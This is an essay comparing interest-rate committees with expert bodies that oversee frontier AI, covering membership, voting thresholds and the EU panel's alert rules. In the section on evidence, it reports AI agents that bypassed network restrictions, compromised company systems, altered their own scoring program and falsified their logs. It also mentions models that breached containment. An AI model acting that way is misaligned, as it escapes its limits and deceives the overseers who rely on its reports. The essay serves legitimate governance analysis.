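# Rotation, voting rights and membership in expert bodies that oversee frontier AI

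## Interest-rate committees and the bodies that oversee frontier AI

Most central banks have a monetary policy committee, the group that sets interest rates. An oversight body for frontier AI is a panel, board or council that assesses, warns about or makes decisions on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments, the United Nations and AI companies have created several since 2023. Each founder has had to decide how many people sit on the body, who they are, who votes, for how long and under what rule. Central banks faced the same questions decades earlier, and their committees have much longer records than any AI body. Economists have used these records, which include votes by name, speeches and, in some cases, full transcripts, to study how a committee's design affects its decisions.

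### What a rate-setting committee decides

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans of their Federal Reserve balances. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, a change in that rate affects other short-term rates, exchange rates and long-term rates, and eventually employment, output and prices. Interest-rate committees raise rates to restrain inflation and lower them to support jobs and growth.

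Interest-rate committees normally move rates in multiples of 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Gerlach (2026) explains in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that a fixed step keeps the number of options small. Proposals for other amounts complicate the choice, as when Willem Buiter, then an outside member of the Bank of England's committee, suggested a move of 40 basis points in March 1999. At most meetings, therefore, members choose between raising rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged.

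Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that two officials dissented on 28 October 2026, when the FOMC left rates unchanged. A dissent is a formal vote against the adopted decision; a member can also disagree in discussion and then vote with the majority. A week later the Bank of England raised its rate to 4 per cent by eight votes to one. Popowicz (2026) noted in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* that the previous vote had been six to three against a rise.

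### Why central banks moved from one governor to a group

Many central banks once left interest-rate decisions to the governor. *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Vandenbussche, 2006) cites a survey from 2000 in which 29 of 34 central banks had given these decisions to committees of three to eighteen people. The Bank of England and the Bank of Japan had switched only a few years before. *Decision-making structures*, a chapter by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank and forum for central banks, gives a later count of 47 central banks, from about 2008. A board set monetary policy in 62 per cent of them and the governor alone in 15 per cent. The rest were national central banks in the euro area, which no longer set their own rates.

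One reason to give interest-rate decisions to a group is to reduce the risk of depending on one person's judgement and health. In *The Governance of Monetary Policy*, a report for the review of Australia's central bank, Gai (2023) notes that Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, had a mental breakdown during the sterling crisis of 1931, and considers it an important factor in the bank's indecision. Gai also quotes the economist Lars Svensson, who reviewed New Zealand's single-governor system in 2001 and warned that a later governor might lose confidence under pressure and let policy go wrong.

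Groups also pool information. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose *n* members, an odd number, choose between two options, each member is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

and this rises with *n* whenever *p* is above one half. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73 per cent of the time. The gain shrinks when members copy one another, because their errors then coincide. It also shrinks when they leave the hard reading to colleagues, because *p* falls.

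There are also political reasons to use a committee. The BIS observes that societies are reluctant to hand state power to one person, especially where the goals involve trade-offs between interest groups. Vandenbussche adds a temptation specific to monetary policy. A policymaker can raise output temporarily by letting inflation run higher than people expect, but people learn to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and no lasting gain in output. In theory, a well-designed committee can weaken this temptation, with a larger effect where political pressure is strong.

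Groups also have drawbacks. Members may feel less accountable, settle on logically incoherent compromises, or ignore facts that do not fit the shared view. Researchers disagree about whether groups are also slower. Israel moved interest-rate decisions from its governor to a committee in 2010, and Gai summarises a study by Riboni and Ruge-Murcia that found fewer and smaller rate changes afterwards. In laboratory experiments by Blinder and Morgan, however, groups made fewer mistakes than individuals and showed no more inertia. The Israeli evidence carries considerable weight because it comes from policymakers whose decisions had real consequences, but it covers only one change in one country.

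### Three committees

The Federal Open Market Committee has twelve voting members. Seven are governors of the Federal Reserve Board, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms. Governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, staggered so that one ends every two years. The president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York always has a vote, and the other eleven regional bank presidents share the remaining four in one-year turns. Presidents without a vote still attend and speak, so a full meeting has 19 participants. According to the Federal Reserve, Congress chose the regional structure to give the system a broad perspective on economic activity across the country.

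The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) consists of six Executive Board members, who run the bank in Frankfurt, and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. According to the ECB, there have been 21 governors since Bulgaria adopted the euro in 2026, which brings the council to 27 members. Each vote on interest rates counts equally, whatever the size of the governor's country, and since 2015 the governors have taken turns voting. The council decides on rates every six weeks.

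The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, all of whom vote. Five are insiders: the governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for up to two three-year terms. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Committee* says that members do not represent groups or areas. A Treasury representative attends and may speak but has no vote.

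### What AI oversight bodies do

Bodies that oversee frontier AI do at least five different jobs, and the word "oversight" hides how little some of them have in common.

| Task | Current example | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write assessments | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established | Governments, if they choose to |
| Issue warnings | The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts, which can send formal alerts about a model | The European Commission's AI Office |
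| Evaluate models | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities | Developers and the government |
| Approve or block a release | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who can hold a model back | The company |
| Choose a company's directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the company's board | The directors they elect |

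A committee that can hold back a model is most like the FOMC, because a few people decide on a proposal and their decision takes effect. The UN panel resembles the FOMC mainly in the discussion before a vote, since an assessment can include a range of views side by side. Anthropic's trustees influence releases only indirectly, through the board members they appoint. The UK institute is an organisation with staff, so questions about votes and seats arise only if a group has to approve its findings.

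### How far the two jobs resemble each other

Rate decisions all lie on one scale, so researchers can place each committee member on a line from dove, more worried about jobs and growth, to hawk, more worried about inflation. *Monetary policy committees, voting behaviour and ideal points* (Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes, 2016) reports that a single dimension predicts members' votes with little error. Members who disagree can also compromise on the size of a change, such as 25 basis points instead of 50. An AI body might have to judge in one year whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, whether a safeguard works and whether a laboratory can protect its systems from theft. A member who is strict on the first question may be lenient on the last. A compromise between two such members may be a set of conditions that neither would have defended alone.

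Interest-rate committees also make decisions more often than AI bodies that decide on releases. With eight regular meetings a year and twelve voters, the FOMC produces up to 96 individual votes annually. That number is about to fall. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal with strategy instead of rates, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. Gerlach explains that economic conditions imply a desired rate, which drifts over time, so the gap between the desired rate and the actual one grows until the committee next decides. If the drift is steady, going from eight decisions a year to six makes the average gap a third larger. Each meeting then carries more risk, large moves become more common, and members have to look further ahead. AI bodies that decide on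 releases make even fewer decisions, each with high stakes, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the design works.

Rate-setters also get feedback on their decisions, although slowly, because policy takes a long time to work. Inflation and unemployment figures appear regularly, and anyone can compare inflation with the Fed's 2 per cent goal. An AI body that blocks a release never sees what harm, if any, it prevented. If it approves a release and a quiet year follows, it has learned little about a disaster that had a one-in-fifty chance of happening. It also has no agreed numerical target. This matters because, in the literature Gai reviews, committees pool information well only when members share an understanding of the goal.

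A committee that raises interest rates too far can cut them at the next meeting, but this does not fully undo the mistake. Gai warns that even small mistakes can lock in later decisions and take time to correct. Whether an AI mistake can be reversed depends on what kind it is. A company can end an unnecessary delay, although the delay will still have lost money and benefits. It can usually withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are on thousands of other people's machines.

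Interest-rate committees and the bodies that oversee frontier AI differ most in the evidence available to them. Economic statistics are largely public, while the evidence about a frontier model sits mainly with the company that built it. The UN panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, dealt with a case of this kind. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), between May and July AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers with full access noticed unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. The agents had also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. A price index can contain errors, but not from tampering by the thing it measures.

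Reading such evidence takes expertise, and most of the people who have it work in the industry. The Bank of England can recruit its outside members from universities, finance and research institutes. They serve part-time, and the code in the Bank's *Conflicts of interest and the Monetary Policy Committee* covers both them and the insiders, who must work only for the Bank. In AI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the people able to do the work have often worked for a laboratory or will do so later. That raises the risk of capture, in which the companies a body oversees, or another outside interest, steer it away from its mandate.

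### Where borrowed models of oversight break down

A rate-setting committee carries out its decisions with the central bank's own instruments, but a body that oversees AI has to make someone else comply. *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, examines that problem using the model of bank supervision, the inspection of individual banks, which is separate from setting rates. Anthropic has also cited bank supervision as a model and has promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that this plan lacks three features of bank supervision: a bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement, the supervisor can escalate in known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and it can finally act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk and the right to publish has none of these protections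 or powers, and the researchers could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. OpenAI's committee does not answer the objection, since its members are the company's own directors.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose introducing oversight in stages. First, each laboratory would record who made every consequential decision and who challenged it, and would publish a summary. It would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, the power to halt a short list of actions, such as training runs above a stated size. Legislation would come last. Banking offers a precedent for that order. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks agreed to be inspected by their own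 clearing house, which could suspend or expel any that did not pass. Statute later replaced that agreement.

The paper also lists fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from the football referee to the nuclear launch that needs two keys, and acknowledges where they fall short. Peer review is too slow for AI. Bank supervision stops at national borders, while AI models cross them. Published model weights can't be recalled the way cars can. A checklist fails against a system that can read it and plan around it. Some of the mechanisms have also failed in their original fields. Switzerland's financial supervisor voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues present the fifty cases as illustrations, not as proof that an arrangement will transfer. This is appropriate, because they picked the cases to fit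 the principles. Three of the four also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

One of their demands is that an identifiable person, "not a committee, function, or title", own each consequential decision, because it can become unclear who is responsible in a group. Central banks moved the other way, from a named governor to a board. A committee can meet much of the demand if it publishes each member's vote and makes members answer for it, but of the seven countries Gai compared, only the United Kingdom actively held members to account for their individual decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch a body of five to seven named members serving three-year terms, none of them from a laboratory or fund under judgement. It would judge what laboratories publish about who holds control, and would not test models. A majority of the other members could remove a member, but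 the sketch includes no rule for reaching a judgement.

### Which findings should carry over

Findings about group behaviour are the most likely to apply to bodies that oversee AI, because they do not depend on interest rates. Gai cites research in which people who expected to work alone remembered more of what they read than people who expected to work in a group. Committee members also tend to keep doubts to themselves as one speaker after another agrees with the governor. There is no obvious reason why AI experts would behave differently in either case. If the Israeli result holds more widely, they should also be attached to the status quo. That would favour release where a company can release a model unless the body objects, and delay where the company must wait for approval.

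Incentives should push members of AI oversight bodies in the same direction as members of interest-rate committees, though perhaps not with the same strength. Members of any expert body have reason to care who can reappoint them, who sees their votes and where they might work next. The prospect of a later job may well influence members more in AI than in central banking, because there are so few employers in frontier AI.

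Even within central banking, results are hard to generalize. Eijffinger and colleagues warn that most studies draw on the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England and amount to case studies. Their example is regional bias, in which members give their home region more weight than the body's mandate does. Researchers in one study found a fairly small regional bias at the FOMC and would not assume the same of other central banks. Results that may not hold at the European Central Bank need at least as much caution when applied to an AI panel.

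Effect sizes measured in interest-rate committees should not be applied to bodies that oversee frontier AI. An estimate of how many basis points a new member adds to the interest rate has no meaning for a body that approves models or writes reports. Market reactions are also a poor guide to how predictable an AI body's decisions are. Traders bet on the Fed's next move in markets tied directly to the interest rate, so prices show how well they predicted it. Shares in an AI company might fall when a body blocks a release, but the fall would reflect both surprise at the decision and the profits investors expect the company to lose.

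## How many members vote, and how many votes it takes to act

Economists can test in a laboratory whether a group judges better than one person by giving both the same task and scoring their answers. Every founder of an oversight body has to choose how many members vote and how many votes are enough to act, and the results are relevant to both choices.

### Groups against individuals in the laboratory

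As vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board in the 1990s, Alan Blinder got the impression that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that impression in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* with two games, played mostly by Princeton undergraduates.

In the first game, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. Before one of the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the player had to guess which. A correct guess earned 60 points, and the player lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess. A central bank faces a similar problem when figures arrive month by month and it must decide whether it has seen enough to act. A hundred students took part in groups of five, sometimes playing alone and sometimes together around one screen.

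Groups named the right colour 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent, so groups made about a third fewer errors. Groups waited an average of 6.60 draws after the change before guessing, hardly longer than the individuals' 6.40, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second game, students set the interest rate to steer a simulated economy, and groups beat individuals by almost the same margin.

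Blinder and Morgan repeated the economic game with 252 students at Berkeley in *Leadership in Groups* (2008). Groups again scored higher than individuals and needed no more data before changing the rate. Players set the interest rate for twenty "quarters". Unemployment started near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent, until a lasting shock at some point in the first ten quarters disrupted the economy. Random noise partly hid the shock, and a rate change took one quarter to affect unemployment and two to affect inflation. Players lost ten points for each percentage point by which either figure missed its target, and ten more whenever they changed the rate.

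These experiments measure speed by how much data a group wants before it acts. Blinder and Morgan ignored how long the discussions took, reasoning that the length of a rate-setting meeting is unimportant. Discussion time might matter a good deal to an AI oversight body with a release date three days away.

At the London School of Economics, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot ran a similar game with committees of five and also found that groups did better (*Committees Versus Individuals*, 2005). They attributed this to committees being able to strip out the effect of one member's bad play, and to players learning from one another's interest-rate choices. Blinder and Morgan reached a compatible result in the published version of their Princeton study, *Are two heads better than one?* (2005). They checked whether a group simply followed its average, median or best player, and none of the three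 explained the scores. Talking seems to have improved the players' judgement more than counting their separate opinions would have.

Unlike members of an AI body, the students knew exactly how the experimenters would score them, saw new figures after every move, and had no past or future employer with a stake in the answer. The experiments are good evidence for using a group, but they give only a weak indication of how much a group would gain when judging whether a model is dangerous.

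### Small and large committees

The Berkeley experiment also compared groups of four with groups of eight. The larger groups did very slightly better, but the difference was often statistically insignificant. Blinder and Morgan point out that eight is still small next to the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank, so the experiment does not show how a group of 19 or 60 would perform.

Berger and Nitsch's *Too Many Cooks?* (2008) compared central bank committees in more than 30 countries between 1960 and 2006. Committees ranged from three to 21 members when the paper was written, and the ECB's Governing Council has since grown to 27. Inflation was lowest where about seven to ten people set interest rates. This fits the common view that three members are too few and 20 too many, but it is a correlation. Countries choose the size of their committees, and a country that seats many people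 to satisfy its regions may differ from others in ways that also affect inflation.

Larger committees need more time to hear from every member. If each of nine members speaks for five minutes, one round takes 45 minutes. With 60 members, it takes five hours, not counting any replies. Large committees therefore tend to rely on prepared statements, and members lose the chance to learn from one another, which helped the students in London.

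The other drawback is free-riding, in which members leave the work to their colleagues. Suppose each member is right seven times in ten about whether a model is dangerous. If the committee decides by majority, a given member's vote settles the outcome about 14 per cent of the time in a committee of nine, but less than once in a thousand decisions in a committee of 60. A busy professor who knows this has little reason to spend a weekend on a technical appendix. Gai cites research in which people who expected to work in a group remembered less of what they read, which suggests that the temptation is real.

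An AI body has more reason to have many members than a central bank does, since it may need experts in biological weapons, network security and model training, and no nine people cover all of that well. It can get this breadth without the drawbacks of a large group if a few specialists examine each case and the full membership only votes. But most voters then depend on the same few colleagues.

### Why shared evidence weakens the jury theorem

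Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that members err independently, and the urn game shows how much this assumption matters. If five students were each right 84.3 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right 97 per cent of the time. The actual groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time.

The comparison is rough, because students differed in skill and groups chose when to stop drawing. But one clear reason for the shortfall is that all five students in a group watched the same draws, so a chance run of blue balls from a mostly red urn misled all of them. Discussion could correct a careless reading of the draws, but it gave the group no information beyond the draws they had already seen.

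Experts on an AI body will often be prone to the same errors. They may all rely on one set of tests run by the developer, so that a flaw in the tests affects every vote. Even when their evidence differs, experts who trained in the same few laboratories will tend to overlook the same warning signs.

### Choosing how many votes raise an alarm

The theorem assumes a simple majority, but a body can set a different threshold, meaning the number of votes it needs before it acts. Take a body of nine whose members independently judge each model correctly seven times in ten, whether the model is dangerous or safe. If *k* votes raise an alarm, the two error rates are

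missed dangers = Σ C(9, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

false alarms = Σ C(9, j) · 0.3ʲ · 0.7⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 9.

The last column of the table shows the total harm from errors over 100 models if one model in ten is dangerous and missing a danger is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed danger as 50.

| Votes needed | Dangers missed | Safe models that trigger an alarm | Cost per 100 models |
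|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 54% | 50 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 27% | 37 |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 58 |
| 6 | 27% | 2.5% | 137 |
| 7 | 54% | 0.4% | 269 |

Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. A simple majority gives them equal importance, which makes sense only if they do about equal harm after weighting by how often each kind of model comes up. In the example, the best threshold is four votes, one short of a majority.

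The reason becomes clear from a single split vote. Lowering the threshold from five to four changes the outcome only when exactly four members vote for an alarm, so the question is how likely danger is in that case. Each vote for danger multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount:

odds of danger after *k* votes = prior odds × (0.7/0.3)²ᵏ⁻⁹.

If the prior odds of danger are one to nine, and four members vote that there is danger while five vote that there isn't, the odds fall to about one to 21. A missed danger is as bad as 50 false alarms, so the alarm is worth raising at any odds better than one to 50, including these. If the vote is three to six, the odds fall to about one to 114, and the alarm is not worth raising.

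The right threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed danger is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, three votes should be enough. If the two are equally harmful, the body should require six, because safe models are far more common and most mistakes would be false alarms. The same body may therefore need different thresholds for different actions. A request for more test results takes a company a few days of work, so a mistaken request does little damage. Mistakenly blocking a release for three months does far more. Frequent false alarms may also slow the response to later warnings, since officials who have looked into ten of them may not hurry to investigate the next.

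These figures depend on an accuracy that nobody has measured. An AI body could still use the method with a range of guesses for that accuracy, and its founders would at least have to write down how much worse they think one kind of error is than the other.

### The same example with shared errors

Suppose that for three models in ten, all nine members rely on the same company test report and vote according to its findings, which are right seven times in ten. For the other models they judge independently, as before. Although each member is as accurate as in the first version, both of the body's error rates rise from 10 to 16 per cent when five votes are needed. When three votes are needed, the share of dangers missed rises from 0.4 to 9 per cent.

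No threshold can bring the misses below 9 per cent, because a misleading report leads all nine members to vote wrongly. Requiring four votes still gives the lowest loss under the earlier weights, but the loss per 100 models more than doubles, from 37 to 79. Adding members hardly helps, since even a majority vote among 60 people would miss 9 per cent of dangers if all of them relied on the same report for the same three models in ten.

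This is a deliberately extreme case of dependence. Members who read the same report will usually trust it to somewhat different degrees, and a low threshold then gives the sceptics more say. Still, founders who worry that the body will miss dangers would probably gain more from a second source of evidence, such as tests by a government institute, than from adding seats or lowering the threshold.

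### Majority, supermajority and consensus

Blinder and Morgan also compared majority rule with unanimity. In the urn game, each group of five students played 30 rounds under each rule. Half of the groups started with majority rule and half with unanimity. The rule made practically no difference to the quality of the decisions or to how much data the groups wanted before deciding.

Requiring unanimity would still carry risks for an AI body. The students shared a goal and had the same evidence, so a doubter had every reason to accept a good argument. In the earlier example, a unanimity rule would miss 96 per cent of dangers if nine members voted independently and never changed their minds. Unanimity works only to the extent that discussion leads members to agree, and discussion does that less well when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

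Unanimity also changes how people vote. Under that rule, a member's vote matters only if everyone else votes for the alarm, so a doubter may reason that eight colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and vote with them. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this logic to criminal juries and showed that requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people, the error the rule is supposed to prevent.

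A higher threshold gives more power to those who want nothing to happen. In a body of *n* members that needs *k* votes to act, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block action. In a body of nine, that means five members if a simple majority is required, four if six votes are required, and one if the vote must be unanimous. An outside interest that wants to keep the body from raising an alarm has to win over only enough members to block the vote.

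Blinder and Morgan describe the Bank of England's committee as deciding more or less by true majority vote and the ECB's Governing Council as striving for consensus. Members of an AI body who want consensus on an alarm can agree on softer wording, but then the recipient may not notice that several of them were seriously worried.

Reporting the vote count with the alarm would solve part of that problem. In the example with independent members, the chance that the model is dangerous is 21 per cent if the alarm passes with exactly five votes and 98 per cent if it passes with eight. An official who receives only the alarm cannot tell these cases apart and may treat a near-certain danger as a marginal one.

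### What happens when the body cannot agree

If no proposal to change interest rates wins a majority, the existing rate stays in force until the next meeting. A deadlocked vote at an AI body also leads to a default outcome, and the body's founders choose whether that default is to release a model or delay it.

Whether votes are needed to block a release or to approve it matters as much as the threshold. In the example where members judge independently, a body that needs six of nine votes to block a release lets through 27 per cent of dangerous models and holds up 2.5 per cent of safe ones. If it needs six votes to approve a release instead, it lets through 2.5 per cent of dangerous models and holds up 27 per cent of safe ones. A supermajority requirement makes it harder to depart from the default, so requiring one to block releases makes oversight more lenient, even though the rule may sound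 strict.

When a decision needs the votes of a set share of all members, anyone who is ill, travelling or undecided in effect votes for the default. A vacancy has the same effect if the number of votes needed stays fixed, so a government that wanted a weaker body could leave seats empty.

A body can also require different numbers of votes to start and extend a delay. For example, three members could hold a release for two weeks while they gather evidence, but the release would then go ahead unless five members voted to extend the hold. A small group could then act quickly on a serious worry without being able to stop a product indefinitely. This arrangement suits mistakes that a company can reverse. Model weights can't be recalled once they are public, so the body's founders might prefer that a hold on releasing them continue until a majority lifts it.

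### How the EU's scientific panel issues an alert

The EU's scientific panel is much larger than any rate-setting committee. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026. That is the maximum under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works.

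The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. *Article 90* of the AI Act allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The alert must name a contact at the company providing the model and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add other information it considers relevant, which could include the vote count, but it doesn't have to.

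Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. More serious steps then require more members to agree.

| Step | Members who must agree, out of 60 | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Begin drafting an alert | No minimum | No one |
| Ask for a hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair, who may pass the request on |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a company | 20 | The AI Office |
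| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office can close it without action |

This order fits the reasoning about harm from mistakes, since a mistaken question does less damage than a mistaken warning. The Commission gave a similar reason for requiring a majority, citing the possible implications of an alert for the company concerned.

Once 31 members have agreed, the panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert later. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert, counted from when the alert is complete. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the AI Office can demand information from the company, evaluate the model or require the company to take measures. It can also close the alert.

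### Whether 31 votes is the right number

An earlier draft required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, argued in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that such a high threshold could cause deadlock and was unnecessary, because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. The final text requires a simple majority.

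The choice between a simple majority and a two-thirds rule could matter a great deal. If all 60 members vote, each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a simple majority (31 votes) would miss about 0.09 per cent of dangers, while a two-thirds rule (40 votes) would miss 24 per cent. In a large group, the outcome depends mainly on how the required share of votes compares with the members' accuracy. When a model is dangerous, about 70 per cent of these members will vote for an alert, which is well above one half but only just above two thirds.

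The final rule works less well when members are absent. The regulation requires a majority "of the members", which on its plain wording means 31 votes however many people take part. If 50 members vote, 62 per cent of them have to support the alert, and the share of missed dangers in the example rises to 8 per cent. If only 40 vote, 78 per cent have to support it, and the panel misses four dangers in five. A turnout of 40 is plausible because the members are part-time experts with other jobs. At the same turnout, the panel would miss fewer than one danger in a hundred if it needed only a majority of those voting, with a minimum turnout of 40. The panel cannot adopt that rule by itself, because the regulation sets a majority of the members as the minimum.

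The panel's rules of procedure might help, since the regulation says they should cover voting "including through silence procedure". Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, so members who do not reply count as agreeing. The regulation leaves unclear whether silence can count towards the 31 votes needed for an alert. If it can, inattentive members would make alerts easier to issue instead of harder.

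Access to evidence is a more serious problem than turnout. When the AI Office obtains confidential information at the panel's request, it may share it only with the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) and the contributors, of whom there are normally two. The other 57 members must rely on public evidence and what those three can tell them. If they simply followed the majority of the three, and each of the three was right seven times in ten, the panel would miss 22 per cent of dangers even with all 60 voting. The restriction protects trade secrets and limits the risks of circulating sensitive test results widely, but on the hardest cases it may leave the panel only as accurate as a committee of three.

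### No reported alert so far

Neither the European Commission's account of the panel's work nor its report on the latest meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), mentions a qualified alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that must be published. It requires publication only of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be made public without identifying the model or company, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert, but the list includes neither.

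The panel has influenced enforcement without a formal alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and afterwards contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the case had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

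The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed the scope of its initial work on cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Advice of this kind needs no vote of 31 members, and it may become the panel's usual way of working. But it depends on the AI Office's willingness to listen, whereas a qualified alert obliges the office to decide whether to act.

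## Which expertise and views to seat

In the voting examples, all nine members were interchangeable. Real members differ in what they know and what they worry about, so the choice of members can matter as much as the choice of voting threshold. The Federal Reserve is an unusually good test of this because some of its voters change every year for reasons unrelated to the economy.

### How hawks and doves change policy

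Hack, Istrefi and Meier (2024), in *Identification of Systematic Monetary Policy*, measured how much the mix of views on the FOMC matters. They used Istrefi's earlier classification of members as hawks or doves, drawn from more than 20,000 newspaper articles and reports by Fed watchers. Each member's label at a given meeting is based only on what the press had written about them by then. There was enough coverage to label 129 of the 147 people who served between 1960 and 2023, and 95 of those 129 kept the same label throughout.

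A member who has always been a hawk scores +1, and one who has always been a dove scores −1. Someone who has switched scores half a point on the current side, and a member without a clear label scores 0. The hawk-dove balance is the average across the voters:

balance = sum of the voters' scores / number of voters.

A committee of five lifelong hawks, one former dove who is now a hawk, four lifelong doves and two unknowns has a balance of 1.5/12, or about 0.13. The actual balance ranged from −0.80 to 0.67.

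Simply comparing hawkish years with dovish ones would be misleading, because the economy also affects who sits on the committee and what they think. High inflation can turn doves into hawks, and US presidents choose governors with the economy and politics in mind. If output then grows slowly, the cause could be the hawks' policies or the inflation that made the committee hawkish.

Hack and colleagues avoided this problem by using the four votes that rotate among regional bank presidents each year on a schedule dating from the early 1940s. A hawkish president's turn may come in a boom or a slump. The average score of these four voters correlates strongly with the committee's overall balance (0.64) but hardly at all with economic growth (−0.02). The researchers used only the part of the balance that these voters explain, so they could treat changes in the committee's views as almost random.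 Presidents without a vote still attend meetings, so the method mainly captures the effect of who votes, and much less the effect of who attends.

The researchers then looked at what happened when the US government unexpectedly raised military spending, as it did for the Vietnam War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimated the effect on output *h* quarters later as

effect = βₕ + γₕ × (balance − average balance),

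where βₕ is the effect under a committee with the average balance and γₕ is the change in that effect as the committee becomes more hawkish.

When expected military spending rose by 1 per cent of GDP, output increased by up to 0.68 per cent if the committee had two more doves than average. If it had two more hawks than average, output fell by up to 0.35 per cent, although this estimate is less precise. Interest rates help explain the difference. The hawkish committee started raising rates within a year, and by the second year they were up by about half a percentage point. Under the dovish committee, rates fell for almost two years.

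Economists usually express such results as a multiplier, the number of dollars by which output rises for each extra dollar of government spending.

| Committee compared with the average | Multiplier after two years | Multiplier after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Two more doves | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| One more dove | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| Average balance | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| One more hawk | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Two more hawks | −4.83 | −1.79 |

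"Two more hawks" is a smaller change than it sounds, because on this scale replacing one lifelong dove with one lifelong hawk also raises the sum of the scores by two.

The figures for hawkish committees are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The dovish figures are firmer, but under a stricter test that allows for the limits of the rotation method, the probability of such a result by chance rises to 8 per cent for one more dove and 12 per cent for two. With a different measure of spending shocks, the four-year multiplier ranges only from 0.88 under two more hawks to 1.74 under two more doves. The main estimates also depend heavily on a few military build-ups.

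The estimates also changed considerably between versions. In February 2022, *Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Hack, Istrefi and Meier, 2022) put the average multiplier after three years close to zero, rising to 2 with one more dove or one fewer hawk. The October 2023 version gave the figures in the table, which the December 2024 version repeats. The estimated effect of one extra dove therefore fell from about two dollars to about one, although the time horizons differ slightly. More doves meant a larger boost to output in every version, so the direction of the effect is much more credible than its size.

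Spending raised output more under the doves, but the hawks were better at containing expectations of inflation, so none of this shows which committee made better decisions. The founders of an AI body make a choice about how cautious it will be even if they leave its membership to chance or habit.

### Where members' views come from

Founders can learn something about candidates' views from their backgrounds. Bordo and Istrefi (2018), in *Perceived FOMC*, used the same press classification to study 130 people who served on the FOMC between 1960 and 2015. They counted 51 consistent hawks, 39 consistent doves and 31 "swingers" who changed sides, and could not classify the other nine.

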